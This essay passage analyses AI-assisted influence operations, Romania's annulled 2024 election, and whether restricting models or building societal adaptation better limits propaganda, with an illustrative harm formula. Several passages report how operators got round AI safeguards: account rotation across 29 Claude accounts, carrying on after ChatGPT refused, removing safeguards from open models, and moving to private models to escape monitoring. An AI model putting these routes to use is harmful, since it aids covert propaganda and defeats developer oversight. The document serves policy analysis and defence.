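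Critics say the American units helped the government suppress lawful speech. A platform may feel unable to ignore a complaint from an agency that could later act against it, even if the agency never asks for a deletion. Rogers accuses the Global Engagement Center of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election, through a research partnership that DiResta helped run. Critics also cite the center's grant to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group whose ratings discouraged advertisers from using some conservative American news sites.

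DiResta replies that the center sent the partnership 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media, and that none asked for anyone to be censored. The partnership passed nine to platforms, which made their own decisions. DiResta is defending her own work, but she links to the full documents, so readers can check her account. Her figures are better evidence about this partnership than about official pressure in general. In June 2024, the Supreme Court dismissed a case about federal contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it did not decide when persuasion becomes coercion.

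Another worry is that officials will pursue only their opponents. Rules about behaviour offer some protection, because investigators can apply them to any government. Meta attributed a network targeting Pakistanis to the Pakistani military and removed it. The Stanford team investigated covert campaigns by contractors linked to the Pentagon. A requirement to publish every tip an agency sends to a platform would also help, but it could show operators how investigators found them.

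Outright bans are harder to defend, partly because they may achieve little. The EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022. *Censorship in Democracy* (2024) compared social media users inside and outside the EU who had interacted with the two outlets. Among the quarter of users whose posts were most slanted towards Russia, the ban reduced that slant by 0.15 standard deviations, but the effect soon faded. The paper suggests that other users made up for the lost material. RT and Sputnik are openly state-run, so the result is only a rough guide to covert operations. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also warn that aggressive removal may strengthen conspiracy theories.

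### Romania's annulled election

Romania went much further than exposing an operation and annulled a presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been far behind in the polls and reported spending nothing on his campaign, won the first round on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court validated that round on 2 December, but on 6 December it annulled the whole election, two days before the run-off and after voting abroad had begun.

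In between, the president had released summaries of intelligence reports that described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active for Georgescu in the last two weeks, and a man who had paid $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu. A study of the campaign that VIGINUM published later described coordinated accounts that filled comment sections to push Georgescu up TikTok's recommendations, and influencers who had taken paid work without knowing which candidate it would help.

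This is good evidence of hidden coordination and undeclared money. The released summaries contained much weaker evidence of who was responsible. They described Russia as targeting Romania and the campaign as resembling Russian methods, but included no proof that Russia ran it. The Romanian outlet Snoop then reported that tax inspectors had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party. The party, a member of the governing coalition, denied trying to help Georgescu. In September 2025, prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order and said that Russia had waged a hybrid campaign against the election, though neither the charges nor the statement is a court finding.

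AI's role is also unclear. The Constitutional Court objected to the opaque use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", but the released summaries mainly described accounts, influencers and TikTok's recommendation system. Restricting language models would probably have had little effect on the payments or the hired influencers.

Nobody has established how many votes the campaign won for Georgescu. He finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate. The campaign would have needed to win him roughly one in six of his 2.1 million votes to put him in the run-off, assuming those voters would otherwise have stayed at home or backed minor candidates. That would be a large effect for political advertising, but it is possible for a little-known candidate whom many voters may have first seen on TikTok.

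The annulment angered people well beyond Georgescu's supporters. Elena Lasconi, the liberal due to face him in the run-off, condemned it as an attack on democracy. Tens of thousands of people protested in Bucharest in January 2025. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, said that month that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances, and should not rely solely on classified intelligence, because the public can't check it. Defenders of the ruling could reply that the run-off was two days away, and that if the court had waited for a full investigation, it might have had to remove a sitting president.

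In March 2025, the authorities barred Georgescu from the new election. George Simion, another far-right candidate, won 41% in the first round in May. He and Georgescu had won a combined 37% in November. Turnout was about 53% both times, so the annulment did not drive voters away in large numbers. The rise in the far-right vote may be a reaction to the annulment, but too much else changed in those six months to tell from the figures. The new election also faced interference. A summary published by the Social Science Research Council lists Romania among the countries whose elections Russia targeted in 2025.

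Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won the run-off with 54%. Simion asked the Constitutional Court to annul that result too, alleging interference by France and Moldova. The court rejected his request.

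## How restriction and adaptation combine

None of the measures described so far stops a determined operator, so companies, governments and newsrooms have to decide how much effort to put into each. The disagreement is about whether restriction or adaptation deserves priority, since few people defend only one. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation alongside capability restriction, and *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of them, presents adaptation as a backup plan for when safeguards fail.

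Most of this debate concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its arguments apply only partly to influence operations, which need less advanced AI and cause harm that is harder to see.

### Arguments for putting adaptation first

Bernardi and colleagues argue that restriction becomes less feasible as AI gets cheaper. The computing power used to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

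Operators were already using GPT-3 to write fake news in 2023, so this argument is close to decisive for routine writing and translation. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) adds that restricting open-weight models would do little against illicit users, who can already get capable ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers can't recall a model after releasing it. The argument is weaker for abilities that only the newest models have, such as planning and running a whole campaign.

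Bernardi and colleagues also point out that safeguards fail. Some developers leave them out, small teams can cheaply remove them from open models, and model weights can leak, as Llama's did a week after Meta let researchers request them. Restriction will therefore always be incomplete, but so will every form of adaptation. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses road safety as a model because deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. That example supports a mixture of responses, since it included measures that changed how people used cars, such as speed limits and awareness campaigns, as well as changes to the cars themselves, such as crumple zones and airbags.

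Restriction also blocks good uses. Bernardi and colleagues note that a model that knows nothing about virology might be less useful to a bioterrorist, but also less useful to a medical student. The trade-off is worse for propaganda. A developer could remove much of a model's knowledge of virology and still have a product that most people want, but a propagandist needs a model that can write, translate and argue, and ordinary users need those skills too.

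In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the models. Their example is phishing, which tricks people into giving up their passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish fraud from marketing. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that a society that relies on restricting AI to a few people or organisations is vulnerable to a single failure, such as a leak.

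Their argument about missing context applies well to influence operations, since a model has no information about which fake account will post its text. The defences against phishing carry over less well. An email filter can stop a phishing message before anyone reads it, and the victim of a theft usually finds out eventually, but a reader persuaded by an invented journalist may never find out. In cybersecurity, defenders can also use AI to find a flaw and then fix it for every user with one update, but no equivalent update can protect an audience from influence operations.

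*Always Account for Adaptation*, a 2026 essay, argues that people will adapt even without a government programme. If AI can argue convincingly for anything, people will stop treating a convincing argument as evidence. The essay predicts that adaptation will fail mainly when a capability is secret, concentrated in few hands and sudden. Persuasive AI is currently none of these, but each fake persona is secret, and people can't discount a message as AI propaganda if they think a neighbour wrote it. One reader of the essay objected that many people don't know how good the models are, and described a streamer who praised the writing in a quiz without realising AI had generated it.

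Someone can support adaptation without thinking that AI is an ordinary technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects that premise but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because it would be dangerous for defenders to slow down while their adversaries speed up.

### Marginal risk

Supporters of open models often argue that regulators should judge them by their marginal risk. This is the harm an open model makes possible beyond what the same people could do with closed models, older software or paid staff. A full assessment has six parts:

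1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm or get round those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Musser's cost model leaves out the cost of building accounts and finding an audience, which may be much higher than the cost of writing. If, for example, writing takes 20% of an operation's budget and an open model cuts that cost by two-thirds, the whole operation becomes only about 13% cheaper.

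The Russian network CopyCop is the best-documented case of an operator running its own open-weight models, but nobody has shown that running them helped its stories spread. The clearer benefit is that AI companies can no longer read its prompts. A marginal-risk assessment based only on text quality would leave out this benefit.

The choice of baseline can also hide a growing risk. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that existing models are a "moving target". If each release were 5% riskier than the last, each increase would look small, but ten releases would raise the risk by 63%. Comparing each model with the tools available in a fixed year would reveal the total increase.

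Openly released models can still have safeguards. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers can meaningfully reduce the risks of models that anyone can download. Safeguards are likely to work better for specialised knowledge than for propaganda, because knowledge of virology is easier to remove from a model than the ability to write persuasively.

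### Arguments for restriction

The writer Derek Thompson argued in 2026 that AI is dangerous in ways its developers can't foresee, and that this justifies government limits on what companies may release. Replying in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor object most to measures that act before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden people who did not cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. A licensing system for AI models might do all three. A company does none of these when it bans a customer it has caught running fake accounts, so their objection does not apply to most existing restrictions on influence operators.

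A more modest argument for restriction is that it gives society time to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages for this reason. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, partly because of fears about disinformation. It released larger versions over nine months and found no evidence of misuse in that period. This doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse, since propagandists may not have wanted such a weak model.

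Narayanan and Kapoor think restriction can now give society a few months at most to adapt. That would be enough time to warn editors about a new trick or make a prebunking video, but not to teach a generation of schoolchildren. It is also unclear how much operators want the newest models. Anthropic reports that none of the influence operations it described in September involved its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's safeguards may have kept operators away, or cheaper models may have met their needs.

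Restriction can also make operations harder for weaker operators. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training models to refuse hinders casual misusers, and Rescorla calls safeguards "modestly effective" on models that companies host themselves. Whether this reduces total harm depends on how many operators go elsewhere. Rescorla cites research on a related case, the 2025 closure of Mr. Deepfakes, a site for sexual deepfakes. The researchers found no overall drop in activity, because users had moved to other sites.

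Investigators can also learn about operators by monitoring the models they use. Narayanan and Kapoor, who complain that there is little research on how malicious users employ AI, acknowledge that proprietary models may be easier to monitor. This is a reason to keep operators on models that can be monitored, though not necessarily to refuse more of their requests.

Restriction puts the burden on the companies that profit from AI. OpenAI accepts some of it and says that disrupting covert interference is part of its mission. Adaptation shifts more of the burden to everyone else, including readers who must check sources and small newsrooms that must vet contributors. Narayanan and Kapoor understand why restriction is "morally satisfying" but point out that it also deprives the public of useful tools.

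Governments neglect adaptation because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas they can restrict AI by giving orders to a few companies. The United States has recently closed several of the units that exposed foreign influence operations. A country that relaxed restrictions because adaptation was better in principle could end up with neither.

### A worked example

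A simple formula shows how the two responses combine:

harm = volume × share reaching real people × effect per person reached

Refusals and account bans by AI companies mainly reduce the volume of content that influence operations produce. Platforms and newsrooms reduce the share that reaches real people, and prebunking and media literacy teaching reduce its effect on each person it reaches.

Suppose an operator publishes 100,000 posts, 2% of them each reach one real person, and one in 100 of those people changes their mind. The operation changes 20 minds. The following figures are also illustrative:

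- Refusals deny the operator 60% of its AI work, but 80% of that work moves to other models or to human staff. The operator loses 12% (0.6 × 0.2), which leaves 88,000 posts.
- Takedowns halve the share of posts that reach real people, from 2% to 1%.
- Prebunking reaches 30% of the audience and weakens the effect on them by 5%, or 1.5% across the whole audience.

The remaining harm is 0.88 × 0.5 × 0.985, or about 43% of the original, so the operation changes about nine minds instead of 20.

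Substitution, the share of denied work that moves elsewhere, makes a large difference:

| Denied work that moves elsewhere | Fall in volume | Harm remaining after all three measures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 49% |
| 80% | 12% | 43% |
| 50% | 30% | 34% |
| 20% | 48% | 26% |
| 0% | 60% | 20% |

With these figures, refusals reduce harm more than takedowns only if less than about 17% of the denied work moves elsewhere. But even if 80% of it moves, refusals reduce harm eight times as much as prebunking, a popular form of adaptation.

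A 10% cut in any of the three quantities reduces harm by 10%, so the formula gives no reason in principle to prefer either response. In practice, the choice depends on which quantity defenders can cut with the fewest resources and the least damage to honest users.

Halving reach is probably optimistic, since most of the engagement bought in the purchasing tests was still visible weeks later. If takedowns reduced reach by only 20%, then 69% of the harm would remain. The 5% figure for prebunking may be optimistic too. It is taken from the gain in recognising manipulation on YouTube, and people who recognise a technique don't necessarily resist it.

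### State units, firms and amateurs

Restriction affects operators differently, depending on how much of their output needs AI and how easily they can replace that AI. The next table keeps the assumption that refusals deny 60% of AI work. Its other figures are guesses, chosen to represent kinds of operator seen in real cases.

| Operator | Output that needs AI | Denied work that moves elsewhere | Fall in volume |
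|---|---|---|---|
| State unit with its own models | 50% | 95% | 1.5% |
| Front organisation with hired researchers | 10% | 80% | 1.2% |
| Commercial firm | 80% | 70% | 14% |
| Lone amateur | 100% | 40% | 36% |

Restricting access to AI barely affects state units. A Chinese team, for example, carried on with its campaign against Sanae Takaichi after ChatGPT refused to help. Restriction also has little effect on front organisations, because people do most of their work, as they did at the Russian-run Social Research Center.

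Restriction hurts amateurs most, because they may have neither staff nor the skill to run a model themselves. But persistent amateurs can get around it. A Bangladeshi operator kept getting access to the same model by rotating through 29 Claude accounts, so restriction probably blocked well below 60% of the work.

Restriction's total effect also depends on who causes the harm. If state units caused 90% of the harm and amateurs 10%, the falls in the table would reduce total harm by only about 5%. If the proportions were reversed, they would reduce it by about 33%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the real proportions.

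AI might increase the amateurs' share. CyberScoop reports Anthropic's conclusion that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. The gap between states and amateurs is probably harder to close in influence operations, because a good model can give an amateur fluent prose but not a state broadcaster's audience. Refusals could do the most good against amateurs who do find an audience, perhaps through one popular account.

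Exposure may also deter state units less than it deters other operators. A commercial firm may lose clients when an AI company names it, and an amateur may fear prosecution. A state unit has a protected budget, and its staff might show a public report to their superiors as proof that they matter. Defenders can still use the report to find the unit's accounts.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every post matters equally, but a few posts usually get most of the attention, and an operator who has to cut back will drop the others first. Suppose 10% of posts provide 90% of the reach. If refusals remove 12% of all posts, all from the other 90%, reach falls by only 1.3%. The effect would be much larger if the operator needed AI for its most successful posts, as the Iranian operators may have needed it for their articles.

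The measures also affect one another. AI companies give platforms tips that help them find fake accounts, but lose the information behind these tips when an operator moves to a private model. In the worked example, takedowns without refusals would leave 49% of the harm. Adding refusals lowers this to 43%, provided that takedowns still halve reach. If the loss of tips meant that takedowns cut reach by only 40%, about 52% of the harm would remain, more than without refusals. Adding refusals reduces harm only if takedowns still cut reach by more than about 43%. This strengthens the case for watching a suspicious account before closing it, as long as the company refuses the most useful requests.

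Operators also adapt to defences. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia describe a move from simple spam bots to AI personas that imitate human behaviour. If restriction and takedowns make crude spam not worthwhile, the remaining operations may publish less but be harder to detect. The formula would reflect the fall in volume but not the increase in the other two quantities.

Adaptation can cause harm of its own. In the worked example, prebunking prevents less than 1% of the original harm once the other measures are in place. If it also made people slightly more suspicious of accurate news, it could easily do more harm than it prevents. *Always Account for Adaptation* predicts that much of AI's impact will be harm of this kind. It suggests that people may stop trusting videos from unknown witnesses, which would end much citizen journalism. Some of that distrust would be reasonable, but it would still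 make it harder for real witnesses to expose abuses. Checking who is speaking, as when a newsroom calls a contributor's university, carries less of this risk because it can also confirm that someone is genuine.

Persuasion in private conversations fits the formula least well. A chatbot that argues with someone on their phone needs no public post, so there is nothing for platforms to take down or journalists to investigate. Suppose an operator's companion app talks with 1,000 people and changes the minds of 50. That is more than twice as many people as the 100,000 posts in the example persuade. Bernardi and colleagues mention that trusted AI companions could make targeted political deception more effective.

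Restriction would matter more here, because the company supplying the model might be the only outsider able to see the conversations. But restriction would fail if the operator ran an open-weight model. *The Open-Weight Problem*, which is mainly about biosecurity, calls such models "unmonitorable", and for a private app that is almost literally true. An app store could still remove the app, but only if someone complained about it or tested it.

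*Always Account for Adaptation* argues that competing AIs would limit the danger, because people could ask another chatbot for the opposite case. That works if they realise that someone is trying to persuade them. Hidden persuasion had little effect in the eight-week experiment, which gives some reassurance about people who don't realise, but the experiment didn't test a companion that someone had confided in for a year.
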